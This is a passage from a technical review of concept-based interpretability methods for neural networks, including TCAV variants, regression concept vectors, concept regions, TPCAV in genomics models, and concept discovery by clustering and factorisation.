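A high score can also mislead, because the added network can use any correlation in the data. If the aromatic molecules in a dataset are also large, a list that includes "large" but not "aromatic" can still score high, even if the model doesn't respond to size. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found a possible sign of this in networks that recognise scenes. One explanation of "bathroom" used the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt that a network works out a class from concepts that are harder to learn than the class. But several weak cues together can identify a room better than any one of them, so the finding is a reason to question such explanations but doesn't refute them.

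Completeness also measures accuracy against the true labels, not agreement with the model. In the toxicity example, the model is wrong for 10% of molecules, and predictions from the concepts alone are wrong for 18%. Since these are yes-or-no predictions, the two could disagree on as few as 8% of molecules or as many as 28%. For a single yes-or-no concept, *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) derives a version that uses the model's predictions instead of the true labels and needs no added network. It amounts to how often someone who knew only the concept could correctly guess the model's prediction. If 40% of molecules contain a ring, and the model classifies 90% of those as toxic but only 30% of the rest, the best guesses are right for 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 78% of molecules. Without the concept, the best guess would be right for 54%.

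Yeh and colleagues also divide the completeness score among the listed concepts, using Shapley values from game theory. Each concept receives the average amount it adds to the score across all the orders in which a user could add the concepts. If concept P alone scores 0.5, Q alone scores 0.4 and both together score 0.8, P adds 0.5 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, so it receives 0.45. Q receives 0.35. In the odd-or-even model with two concepts, each receives 0.5, so this method credits concepts that TCAV may miss.

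Lengthening the list is the natural response to a low score, but someone then has to label examples of every new concept. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* justifies this work on the grounds that clinicians can check the resulting explanations directly. Longer explanations are also harder to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 online participants to find an explanation's concepts in photographs. Participants recognised 72% of the concepts per image when there were 8 and 57% when there were 32, and most wanted no more than 32.

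Another option is to keep the list short and account explicitly for what it omits. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* does this with a set of unnamed variables that represent everything in the input that the concepts don't describe. The calculation assumes that these variables are independent of the listed concepts, which would be hard to defend in chemistry. For example, if the list includes "is a pyrazole" but omits "contains a nitrogen–nitrogen bond", the assumption fails because every pyrazole contains that bond.

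### Fitting a direction to a measurement

A CAV for a graded concept such as "large nucleus" needs a cutoff, and two cell nuclei of almost the same size could then land in opposite sets. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, avoid the cutoff by fitting the direction to the measurement itself. For images x₁, x₂ and so on, with measurements c₁, c₂ and so on, they look for the vector v that makes

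cⱼ ≈ v · h(xⱼ)

with the smallest total squared error. This regression concept vector points towards activations with higher measurements. It takes the place of the CAV in the directional derivative, which then shows whether the prediction rises or falls as nuclei get larger.

Since the TCAV score only counts signs, Graziani and colleagues add a second score, called bidirectional relevance:

Br = R² × (μ / σ)

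Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the derivatives over the test inputs, and R² is the share of the variation in the measurements that the fit explains. Br is negative when higher measurements lower the prediction. To compare several concepts, they divide each Br by the largest absolute Br, which puts all the scores between −1 and 1.

If a concept has R² = 0.6 and derivatives of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for three inputs, the mean derivative is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so Br is 0.6 × 0.3 / 0.1 = 1.8 before rescaling. If the derivatives were −0.4, 0.3 and 1.0, the mean would be the same, but the standard deviation would be 0.7 and Br would drop to about 0.26.

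They tried the method on a network that classifies small patches of lymph-node tissue as tumour or non-tumour with about 92% accuracy. For 300 patches of breast tissue from another dataset, in which the nuclei were already outlined, they computed the average area of the nuclei, two measures of their shape and three of their texture. Two of the texture measures, contrast and correlation, stood out. Contrast, which is high when neighbouring pixels differ in brightness, pushed predictions towards tumour, with a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25. Correlation, which is high when a pixel's brightness is predictable from its neighbours, pushed them strongly towards non-tumour, with a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1. Nuclear area also had a statistically significant effect.

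The result for contrast fits the grading system that pathologists use for breast cancer, which treats unusually dark nuclei as a sign of abnormality. This is reassuring but weak evidence for the method, since the melanoma scores that Nicolson and colleagues rejected also looked right to a dermatologist. The Euler coefficient, a shape measure that depends on holes, provides better evidence. Its fit was unstable and explained almost none of the variance, so the vector was probably close to random. The test on TCAV scores still gave p = 0.01, right at the threshold for significance, but Br was near zero (p = 1.0) because it includes R², which is low when a direction doesn't track the concept's measured values.

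Br does not measure the size of an effect, however. If every derivative in the example were a hundred times smaller, the mean and the standard deviation would shrink together and Br would still be 1.8. A concept with a tiny but uniform influence can therefore outrank one with a large but variable influence. A user who wants to know how much a concept matters should also report the mean derivative. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (Salahuddin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2021) reports that Yeche and colleagues later used regression concept vectors on mammograms and introduced a new metric to overcome shortcomings of both Br and the TCAV score.

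The regression has the same main fault as the ordinary CAV. In the earlier example of rings and molecular size, least squares would give the same misleading direction. The remedy of Pahde and colleagues also applies here, which is to predict each neuron's activation from the measurement and use the slopes as the vector. Users should also compute R² on inputs not used in the fit, because a layer often has more neurons than there are measured inputs, and a regression can then match the measurements perfectly by chance.

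Regression removes the need to agree on a cutoff for the concept, but it still requires an agreed way to measure it. A chemist who wanted a regression concept vector for aromaticity, for example, would have to choose among Solà's thirty indices.

### Regions for scattered concepts

Sometimes the examples of a concept form several separate groups in latent space. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, illustrate this with a network that distinguishes tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Training requires the network to separate the four animals, but not to place the two striped ones near each other. Suppose a two-neuron layer places tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). No straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. The difference of means also fails, because both sets average to (0, 0).

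Crabbé and van der Schaar keep the examples and controls but replace the direction with a region. They use a kernel κ, a function that is large when two activations are close together and small when they are far apart. The concept density at an activation a is

ρ(a) = (average of κ(a, p) over the concept examples p) − (average of κ(a, n) over the controls n)

and it is positive where the concept examples crowd more closely around a than the controls do. With κ equal to e raised to minus the squared distance, a new animal at (0.8, 0.9) has a density of about 0.44. Nearly all of that comes from the tiger nearby. The distant zebra adds almost nothing, but it does no harm either, whereas in a difference of means it would cancel the tiger. In practice, Crabbé and van der Schaar mark out the region with a support vector classifier, which gives a similar curved boundary and doesn't need to compare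 each new input with every example.

Their score for a class, TCAR, is the share of its inputs whose activations lie inside the region. They compared it with the TCAV score on networks that recognise handwritten digits, abnormal heartbeats and bird species. The concepts included loops in digits, types of abnormal heartbeat that cardiologists had defined, and 112 visible traits of birds. For each class-concept pair, they used human labels to find the true share of the class that had the concept. The table shows how closely each score correlated with that share.

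| Network | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

The comparison favours TCAR because TCAR itself estimates the share of a class that has the concept, whereas TCAV measures the concept's influence on the output. The high correlations therefore show that regions locate concepts well. The accuracy tests also support this, since curved boundaries classified new examples much better than flat ones, especially in later layers. But the correlations don't show that the predictions depend on the concepts. If most toxic molecules in a dataset are aromatic and the layer represents aromaticity, TCAR will be high for "toxic" even if the layers after it don't use aromaticity.

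In the paper's scientific example, Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer and asked whether it had learned the five grades that doctors use. Classifiers recognised the grades in the network's activations with 90–100% accuracy, but their boundaries were flat, so the example does not test regions. The network's inputs also included the two Gleason scores from which doctors calculate the grade, so it needed to learn little to recover the grade.

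Regions are attractive for chemistry because "aromatic" may cover several kinds of molecule that a network stores separately, and a region can include them all without averaging them together. But the method will also draw a region around two unrelated concepts if they share a name. Before computing a score, a user could check whether the separate groups correspond to different criteria for aromaticity, such as ring current and stability, and if so, test each group as its own concept.

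### Rival definitions

When experts disagree about which inputs have a concept, the simplest approach is to run the test once for each definition. The results can differ much more than the definitions do. Suppose a layer has two neurons and all the controls have the activation (0, 0). Two molecules that everyone calls aromatic are at (2, 0), and 2-pyridone is at (0, 2). Definition A counts all three as aromatic, as RDKit would. Definition B drops 2-pyridone, which CDK's old detector did not accept. If each CAV is the mean of the examples minus the mean of the controls, and the gradient of the output is (1, −3), the output's sensitivity to the concept is −2/3 under definition A and 2 under definition B, so dropping one molecule reverses the sign.

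| | Definition A | Definition B |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | (2, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) | (2, 0), (2, 0) |
| CAV | (1.33, 0.67) | (2, 0) |
| Derivative | 1.33 − 3 × 0.67 = −0.67 | 2 |

Aromaticity lowers the output under definition A and raises it under definition B, even though the cosine similarity of the two CAVs is 0.89. A user who compared only the vectors might therefore miss how much the choice of definition matters. If every molecule in the class had this gradient, the TCAV score would be 0 under A and 1 under B. Rescaling the CAVs to unit length would change the sizes of the derivatives but not their signs.

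The sign reverses because the definitions differ along the second neuron, to which the output is very sensitive. As its own concept, 2-pyridone gives the direction (0, 2) and a derivative of −6. The derivative under A averages the three examples, (2 + 2 − 6) / 3 = −0.67, so the one disputed molecule outweighs the two undisputed ones. The sign under A therefore depends on how many disputed molecules the chemist happened to collect, and in this example it turns negative once they make up more than a quarter of the set.

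Chemists should therefore report the result under each definition, and preferably also a separate result for the disputed molecules. This takes little extra work, because the network needs no retraining and a toolkit such as OpenEye's can label the same molecules under five sets of rules. If the results agree, the chemist can draw a conclusion about the network without settling what aromaticity is, much as Solà advises for the indices. If they disagree, the chemist can't conclude that the model responds to aromaticity, but may be able to conclude something narrower, such as that it treats pyridones differently from benzenes. Trying five definitions and reporting only the one that reached significance would be cherry-picking.

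A user also has to decide what to do with the molecules that a definition excludes. Under B, 2-pyridone could join the controls instead of being dropped. If the other three controls are at (0, 0), adding it would move the mean of the controls to (0, 0.5) and raise the derivative from 2 to 3.5. Leaving disputed molecules out of both sets is more cautious.

### Different examples of the same concept

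Even users who agree on a definition can get different CAVs if they collect different examples. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this on a network that classifies photographs into 365 types of scene. They computed CAVs for 32 concepts, such as "ceiling" and "rock", once with examples from the labelled collection ADE20k and once with examples from another, Pascal. On average, the two CAVs for the same concept had a cosine similarity below 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular. The highest of the five values they list was 0.27, for "ceiling", and the value for "rock" was slightly negative. Most of the classifiers were accurate within their own collection, so poor classification doesn't explain the difference.

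Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is a difference in what the collections contain. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images. The explanations also differed between the two collections when the researchers used a simpler method, which predicts the network's output from the labelled concepts. The main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal.

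A low cosine, like the high one between definitions A and B, does not establish whether the TCAV scores would agree. Classifiers can separate two sets in many ways in a layer with hundreds of neurons, and their vectors may differ partly in directions that don't affect the output. Even so, the finding weakens one attraction of TCAV, that users can take their examples from anywhere. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend examples that resemble the network's training data. A chemist testing a model trained on drugs should therefore prefer aromatic drugs to aromatic dyes.

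Users can sometimes correct a known bias in their examples. In the melanoma network, Nicolson and colleagues found that the CAVs for black borders depended mostly on the top of the image. When they flipped the example images at random, the CAVs became more accurate and their scores were statistically significant at more layers. A geneticist could similarly shift the DNA motif to random positions.

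Ramaswamy and colleagues changed the photographs but kept the meaning of "rock" fixed. In chemistry both can vary at once, because two groups may use different molecules and different software to label them. To separate these effects, a chemist can first relabel one set of molecules under each definition of "aromatic", then keep one definition and sample new molecules. A result that changes only in the first test depends on the definition. If it changes in the second, the examples are too few or too unrepresentative to support a conclusion under any definition.

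## Testing known concepts in models of gene regulation

Good examples of a concept are easier to make in genomics than in chemistry, because a biologist who wants DNA that contains a particular motif can insert the motif into any sequence. Yang and Mahony (2026) use this advantage in their preprint *TPCAV*, which they describe as the first application of concept attribution to deep learning models in genomics. They found that ordinary TCAV sometimes gave the wrong sign, so they modified it and named the new method TPCAV, for testing with PCA-projected concept activation vectors.

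Most of Yang and Mahony's models predict where a transcription factor binds. Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA and raise or lower the activity of nearby genes, and many recognise a motif of their own. Each model reads 1,024 bases and predicts whether one factor binds within the central 256. Yang and Mahony trained a separate model for each factor in two human cell lines, HepG2 (liver cancer) and H1-hESC (embryonic stem cells), and set aside the models that predicted poorly. Biologists already know roughly what a concept test should find in these models, because a factor's own motif should raise the prediction that the factor binds.

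### Building the examples

Yang and Mahony took their motifs from a published collection that merges near-duplicates and describes each motif by a position weight matrix, a table of how often each base occurs at each position. To make examples of a motif, they picked 5,000 random regions of the human genome and inserted copies sampled from the table, in either orientation and without overlaps. Strong and weak versions of the motif therefore appear roughly as often as the table implies, and nobody has to decide how weak a match can be and still count as a CTCF motif. Placing the copies at random also avoids CAVs that depend on position, which Nicolson and colleagues found in image networks.

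The examples are less natural than this suggests. Each sequence for the binding models contains 12, 24 or 36 copies of a motif, and 36 copies of a 15-base motif would fill 540 of the 1,024 bases. If the motif is rich in the bases G and C, the whole sequence becomes GC-rich, and the CAV may capture GC content instead of the motif.

Repeats and open chromatin have no such table, so Yang and Mahony collected examples. Repeats are sequences that occur many times across the genome, often in mutated copies. For each type of repeat, they took 5,000 instances from the annotations of RepeatMasker, a program that finds repeats, and left out types with fewer. Open chromatin is DNA packed loosely enough for proteins to reach it. Two laboratory methods, DNase-seq and ATAC-seq, measure this accessibility along the genome, and Yang and Mahony used 5,000 peaks in the signal for each cell line as examples.

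Accessible regions also tend to have a distinctive DNA sequence, so a CAV trained on them could reflect sequence as well as accessibility. Yang and Mahony prevented this by pairing each accessibility signal with DNA from an unrelated random region. This is a good solution to entanglement, but it works only because the model takes the signal and the sequence as separate inputs.

A user can thus test a concept without a formula for it, although the annotation software still supplies a definition. For instance, the examples do not include a mutated repeat that RepeatMasker fails to recognise.

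### Why CTCF came out negative

Yang and Mahony first applied plain TCAV to each model's second-to-last layer. In most models, the factor's own motif had a positive influence, as expected. But the test found a negative influence for the CTCF motif on CTCF binding in HepG2 cells, and for the NANOG motif on NANOG binding in stem cells. CTCF binding is strongly associated with the CTCF motif in every cell type, so the error was almost certainly in the test.

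They traced the problem to redundant neurons. In the CTCF model, several neurons in the layer respond to the motif, some raising the prediction and others lowering it. Together they raise it, so the model predicts well. But the classifier that produces the CAV can rely on any neuron that helps it recognise the motif, including one that lowers the prediction.

The preprint illustrates this with five neurons that all detect the motif for the transcription factor FOXA1 and affect the output with weights of +10, +8, +3, +1 and −5. If the motif raises each activation by 1, the output rises by 10 + 8 + 3 + 1 − 5 = 17. But the derivative along a CAV depends on how the classifier spreads its own weights over the five neurons.

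| CAV | Calculation | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 10 + 8 + 3 + 1 − 5 | 17 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 × 22 − 0.9 × 5 | −2.3 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | −5 | −5 |

If the first four neurons have equal weights in the CAV, the sign turns negative once the fifth has more than 4.4 times as much weight as each of them. That would not happen if the five behaved identically, because the classifier's L2 penalty on large weights spreads the weight equally among identical neurons. It could happen if the fifth neuron detected the motif much more reliably than the others.

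Pahde and colleagues proposed the difference of means to address this weakness of classifiers. In this example, it would give the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and the correct derivative, 17. Yang and Mahony compare TPCAV with plain TCAV but not with this simpler alternative.

### The correction

TPCAV adds principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the neurons with new axes. The program samples about ten examples of each concept and standardises every neuron's activation, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. PCA then finds the direction in which the standardised activations vary most, the perpendicular direction in which they vary most after that, and so on. Values along different axes are uncorrelated in the sample. If x is a standardised activation and the columns of V are the new axes, the program computes

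z = xV and r = x − zVᵀ

where z holds the positions along the new axes and r is whatever those axes miss, since a few hundred examples may not span a large layer. The classifier is trained on z and r together. No information is lost, so the network's predictions stay the same.

The score also changes. For each region of interest, the program computes the network's activation and compares it with those of ten random genomic regions, the baselines. An attribution method called DeepLIFT supplies a multiplier for each coordinate, which is roughly the change in output per unit of difference from the baseline. With a for the region's coordinates, b for a baseline's, m for the multipliers and w for the CAV, the score for one baseline is

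S = Σ mₖ × |aₖ − bₖ| × wₖ

summed over the coordinates k. Attribution methods normally keep the sign of aₖ − bₖ. Yang and Mahony drop it because the CAV already specifies which way the concept lies. Suppose a coordinate has a multiplier of 2 and a CAV weight of 1, so that moving towards the concept raises the output. A region 3 units below the baseline would score −6 with the sign kept and +6 without it. The absolute difference therefore affects only how much each coordinate counts, and S is a weighted version of TCAV's directional derivative.

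In the five-neuron example, this corrects the sign of the score even for the worst CAV. Suppose the neurons vary together and equally, so standardising them makes no difference. The first PCA axis is then their shared direction, (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) divided by √5. A region with the motif lies √5 ≈ 2.236 from the baseline along this axis and does not differ from it along the other four. The multiplier for the axis is 17/√5 ≈ 7.60, and the CAV (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) has a weight of 1/√5 ≈ 0.447 on it. The score is therefore 7.60 × 2.236 × 0.447 ≈ 7.6, whereas the same formula without PCA gives −5.

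Yang and Mahony credit the improvement to decorrelation, because the classifier's inputs are no longer redundant, but their formulas suggest a different explanation. Replacing x with z and r leaves all distances and angles between activations unchanged. A linear classifier with an L2 penalty depends only on these, so it should find the same boundary with or without PCA. If so, the improvement comes from the way the score weights the new axes, as in the example, or from standardising the neurons. Pahde and colleagues found that rescaling alone brings a classifier's CAV closer to the true direction. Testing each step separately would settle the matter, but the preprint does not do this.

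The signs improved with TPCAV. The transcription factor's own motif had a positive influence in every binding model, including those for CTCF and NANOG.

### Ranking the motifs

A model can respond to many motifs, so Yang and Mahony also rank them. They measure how well the classifier recognises each motif by its F-score, which combines precision (the share of sequences it labels as examples that really are examples) and recall (the share of real examples that it finds):

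F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The motif concept sensitivity score is the area under the curve of F-score against the number of inserted copies, minus the part of this area that a regression predicts from the motif's GC content. The score is high when a few copies are enough for the classifier to detect the motif.

In most models, the factor's own motif ranked among the top three. It also tended to rank highly only in that factor's model, which is evidence that the method does not simply favour motifs that are easy to detect. Exceptions include the MAX model in HepG2, where MAX's motif group ranked sixth. In such cases, the leading motifs often belonged to factors typical of the cell line, such as HNF4A in liver cells, or were rich in G and C. GC-rich motifs could still come first after the correction for GC content. Yang and Mahony suggest that the models partly use cell-specific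 motifs and GC content as general signs of a regulatory region.

The ranking measures how clearly the layer encodes a motif, not how much the motif changes the prediction, so the sign and size of the influence must come from the TPCAV score. The software's PyPI page, *Testing with PCA projected Concept Activation Vectors*, also presents the two results separately. Its example reports TPCAV scores with an F-score threshold of 0.8, which makes sense because the direction means little if the classifier can't recognise the concept.

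Yang and Mahony also placed four copies of a motif in one 128-base stretch at a time. Even the leading motifs were recognisable only near the central 256 bases, where the model has to predict binding. A biologist who placed all the examples near the edge might wrongly conclude that the model had not learned the motif.

### GC-rich DNA and accessibility

Few repeats passed an F-score of 0.90. Low-complexity GC-rich DNA did so most often across the binding models. The only other consistent result was a run of the base T, which had a positive influence in the FOXA1 model for HepG2. Earlier research had found that FOXA1 and related factors prefer such runs.

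GC-rich regions are often accessible, and transcription factors bind mostly where they can reach the DNA. Yang and Mahony therefore suggest that a model given only the sequence uses GC content as a proxy for accessibility. To look into this, they tested two models from maxATAC, which takes an ATAC-seq signal as well as DNA. One predicts ATF2 binding in a line of blood cells, and the other predicts RUNX1 binding in a leukaemia line. In both, the open-chromatin concept from the matching cell line was the easiest to recognise, and in the RUNX1 model it clearly raised the prediction. GC-rich motifs, which had mostly raised predictions in the sequence-only models, now lowered them.

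The reversal fits the proxy explanation but does not prove it. The maxATAC models differ from the earlier ones in architecture, training data and transcription factors as well as inputs. A redundant proxy should also have an influence near zero, but here the influence was negative. Perhaps, among equally accessible regions, GC-rich ones are less likely to bind these two factors. Training the same model with and without the accessibility signal would be a better test.

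The reversal shows that a concept's sign is specific to a particular model, so "GC-rich DNA promotes binding" and "GC-rich DNA prevents binding" would both be poor summaries of the biology.

### Comparing DNA foundation models

DNA foundation models learn from large amounts of unlabelled sequence, and researchers then adapt them to particular tasks. One of them, DNABERT-2, reads DNA in tokens, or chunks of varying length. Yang and Mahony trained it further to predict FOXA1 binding in a lung cancer line. The resulting model reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.82, against a baseline of 0.51. The motifs of FOXA1 and JUN-type factors both ranked near the top and raised the prediction, in line with earlier evidence that these factors bind together in these cells.

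They also compared pretrained models before any such training. They inserted 3, 6 or 12 copies of each motif into 512 bases and tested how well a linear classifier could recognise the motif from the model's activations. DNABERT-2 did better than Nucleotide Transformer and HyenaDNA at every number of copies. It mostly missed short motifs with little information, while the other two missed a wider range. HyenaDNA models of different sizes performed about equally, so size alone does not explain the gap.

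Yang and Mahony caution that this may not predict which model does best after further training. A linear test also counts a motif as missing if only a curved boundary could separate it in the layer's activations. The comparison therefore shows which model's activations make known motifs easiest to read, and biologists could reasonably choose a different model for prediction.

### Finding motifs from scratch

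TF-MoDISco is the usual tool for summarising what a DNA model has learned, and it needs no list of motifs. Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018) describe the method in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*. It starts from an importance score for every base in many sequences, adds up the scores in a sliding window, and keeps the segments, called seqlets, whose totals stand out from those expected by chance. It then groups the seqlets by whether they raise or lower the prediction, and clusters similar ones within each group to form motifs. A biologist can afterwards compare these motifs with those in a database.

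Yang and Mahony ran TF-MoDISco on their binding models and got broadly the same results as with TPCAV. For most factors, the factor's own motif was among the top three patterns. But because TF-MoDISco clusters positive and negative seqlets separately, the same motif can appear in both groups. In both CTCF models, the CTCF motif was the leading pattern in both groups. FOXA1, FOXA2 and JUND in HepG2 gave similar results. Yang and Mahony suspect that the models sometimes give negative scores to extra copies of a motif or to the bases beside it.

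They present TPCAV's single score as an advantage because it avoids this ambiguity. A single score is easier to report, but the ambiguity may be real. If a second copy of the motif does lower the prediction in some sequences, one overall score hides the clue to this that TF-MoDISco provides.

Yang and Mahony also say that, to their knowledge, no other global method can interpret models that read tokens. That seems too strong. Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues (2021), in *Global importance analysis*, test a pattern by embedding it in many sequences and averaging the change in prediction:

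importance = average of [f(sequence with the pattern) − f(same sequence without it)]

They applied this to networks that predict how proteins bind RNA, but the calculation uses only predictions, so it should work for any model that accepts a sequence. For a motif, it is also more direct than a CAV. In the five-neuron example, it gives 17 without using a classifier, which could pick the wrong neuron. Its main danger, which TPCAV shares, is that results can mislead if the artificial sequences are too unlike real ones.

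TPCAV is more useful for concepts that a biologist cannot simply insert, such as a varied family of repeats, and for examining how a layer represents several concepts at once. In the FOXA1 model, for instance, motifs with similar sequences had similar CAVs.

### Answers known in advance

Recovering a factor's own motif is a necessary test, and plain TCAV failed it twice. TPCAV's perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems, because every expected answer was positive and a method biased towards positive scores would also have passed. A motif known to prevent binding would have been a useful control. TPCAV can give negative scores, as it did for GC-rich motifs in maxATAC, but the right answer there was unknown. Yang and Mahony also developed the correction after seeing the two failures, and the evidence that it fixes them comes from the same set of models.

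CTCF is also a fairly easy case. In *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) compared five methods that score individual bases, using three DNA foundation models and experimentally supported binding sites. In the model they report in most detail, each method's highest-scoring stretch usually overlapped the true CTCF site by more than half. For SP1 and TBP, which bind in GC-rich and AT-rich DNA respectively, the overlap was close to zero for most sequences. None of the five is a concept method, but the result suggests that findings about GC content need the most checking. Zhou and colleagues add that an explanation can match known biology by coincidence without reflecting how the model works. They recommend masking the supposedly important bases and comparing the effect on the prediction with that of masking random bases.

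A strong classifier and a plausible sign don't show how often the model uses a concept. Yang and Mahony examined this in BPNet, a network that predicts the binding of four factors in mouse stem cells. They kept only the part of each activation that lies along a chosen CAV and traced its contribution back to the DNA. For most factors, the factor's own motif contributed most. For Nanog, however, the motif of Sox factors contributed most, and the Nanog-related motif was not especially prominent even though it had a positive TPCAV score. A concept can therefore strongly influence the model's predictions in principle but matter at few of the factor's binding sites.

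BPNet also produced results that nobody had predicted. The SINE B1 and B2 repeat families had a positive influence on the predictions for Klf4 only, and two virus-derived repeats did the same for Nanog and Oct4. These findings are the most interesting to a biologist but the least secure, because recovering CTCF motifs is little evidence that they are correct. They might reflect biology, or a motif that happens to lie inside the repeats. A biologist could check by deleting the motif from the repeats and running the model again. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) presents a more formal procedure, which tests groups of units in a DNA model while limiting false positives.

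All of these concepts were in the library from the start. TPCAV ranks them against one another but doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour they explain together, which the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues would do. Half of a model's accuracy could depend on a motif that nobody has catalogued, and the CTCF motif could still rank first.

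## Discovering concepts by clustering or factorising a layer

To find a motif that nobody has catalogued, a biologist has to look for structure in the model's activations instead of starting from a list of known motifs. Any large set of activations contains many patterns, so each discovery method needs a rule for which ones count as concepts. This rule replaces the examples that a TCAV user would supply.

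Most of these methods solve versions of one problem, as *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) points out. Let A be a table of activations with one row for each input and one column for each neuron. The program looks for two smaller tables, U and W, such that

A ≈ UWᵀ

Each column of W is a candidate concept vector, and each row of U gives the amount of each candidate in one input. Many pairs of U and W fit A about equally well. According to *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), the methods differ only in the constraints they place on U and W.

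The constraints can change the result completely. Suppose a layer has three neurons. A molecule with a ring produces the activations (2, 1, 0), a molecule with a chlorine atom produces (0, 1, 2), and a molecule with both produces (2, 2, 2). The program gets these nine numbers without labels, and a chemist wants it to find the ring and the chlorine.

### Clustering pieces of photographs

The simplest constraint is that each input contains exactly one concept. The k-means algorithm sorts activations into a preset number of groups so that each activation is as close as possible to its group's average. With two groups, the molecule that has both features is equally far from the other two and could join either. With three groups, "ring and chlorine" becomes a concept of its own.

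*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) reduces this problem by cutting each input into pieces, which are more likely to contain a single concept. Its method, ACE, starts with 50 photographs of one class. It cuts each photograph three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. It resizes each segment, pads it with grey and runs it through the network. Then k-means sorts the activations into 25 groups, and ACE keeps the 40 segments closest to the centre of each. It discards groups that are very small or come from only a few photographs. The remaining groups serve as concept examples for TCAV.

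People could easily recognise ACE's concepts. Thirty participants picked the odd one out from six images 99% of the time, compared with 97% for hand-labelled concepts. They agreed less when asked to describe a concept in one word, with an average of 56% choosing the most common word or a synonym. ACE also identified the players' jerseys as the most important concept for "basketball", which few users would have listed first. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training images that Ghorbani and colleagues inspected.

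ACE can return several concepts that a person would merge, such as wavy, calm and shiny sea. It can also lose concepts by discarding small groups. Discarding them makes sense for a patch of grass in one photograph, but it might also remove a rare DNA motif.

### What to cut in a DNA sequence

Ghorbani and colleagues used photographs because grouping pixels into meaningful units is simple. Segmentation software can follow changes in colour, but a DNA sequence has no visible boundary between a motif and the bases beside it. Windows of fixed length would split some motifs. Each window would also need padding to the model's full input length, which could produce sequences unlike any in the training data. A motif's position matters too, because the binding models that Yang and Mahony tested recognised motifs mainly near the centre.

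A cell profile, which lists how active each gene is in one cell, is even harder to segment. The order of the genes is arbitrary, so neighbouring entries may have nothing in common. A biologist could group the genes by known function, but that would bring back the predefined list that discovery was meant to avoid. Molecules do divide into functional groups, though the division can depend on the software's rules for aromaticity.

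Methods for sequences can avoid segmentation. TF-MoDISco selects stretches of DNA by their importance scores, and *COCKATIEL* (2023) uses excerpts of text. Other methods leave the input whole and divide the layer. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) gives every position in an image network's layer its own row in A, and *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) does the same for each square of a chessboard. This could also work for a DNA model that computes an activation at each position, but not for a network that compresses a whole cell profile into one activation.

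### Non-negative factorisation

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) lets an input contain several concepts but never a negative amount of one. It solves

minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖² subject to U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. For the three molecules, NMF with two concepts recovers (2, 1, 0) for the ring and (0, 1, 2) for the chlorine, up to scale, and the last molecule contains one unit of each. No other pair of non-negative vectors fits all three exactly. The method suits layers that set negative numbers to zero. For other layers, a user can set the negative entries to zero first, as *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) does, but this throws away whatever those entries encoded.

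*Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review, reports that Zhang and colleagues compared NMF with k-means and principal component analysis on image networks and found NMF's concepts the most interpretable. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) builds a fuller procedure around NMF. It collects the images that the network assigns to a class, including those it misclassifies, to explain the model rather than the labels. It then factorises the activations of random crops from these images, using crops instead of segments to avoid grey padding. For a new image, it keeps W fixed and finds the non-negative amounts of each concept that best rebuild the image's activation.

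Late layers tend to merge the concepts of a class. If a user doesn't understand a concept, CRAFT can split it by taking the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and factorising their activations at an earlier layer. CRAFT can also trace a concept back to the pixels that triggered it.

To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1 and records the output Y. The total Sobol index of concept i is

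Sᵢ = (average variance of Y when only concept i varies) / (total variance of Y)

If m₁ and m₂ are the random multipliers and the output is 3m₁ + m₂, the Sobol indices are 0.9 and 0.1. The index also includes interactions between concepts, which TCAV can miss. When Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance, the network's score fell faster with the Sobol ranking than with the TCAV ranking.

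Their test of usefulness measured how well people could predict the network's answers on new images after studying explanations. The table gives these participants' accuracy divided by that of people who had seen no explanations, so 1 means no benefit.

| Task | CRAFT | ACE | Best heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 1.53 | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| Leaves | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 0.87 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

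The leaves came from a palaeobotanical dataset and are the closest of the three to a scientific problem. CRAFT was barely better than a heat map for the leaves, and for foxes, people did worse with CRAFT than with no explanation. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some of CRAFT's concepts are hard to label and that the factorisation need not have a unique solution.

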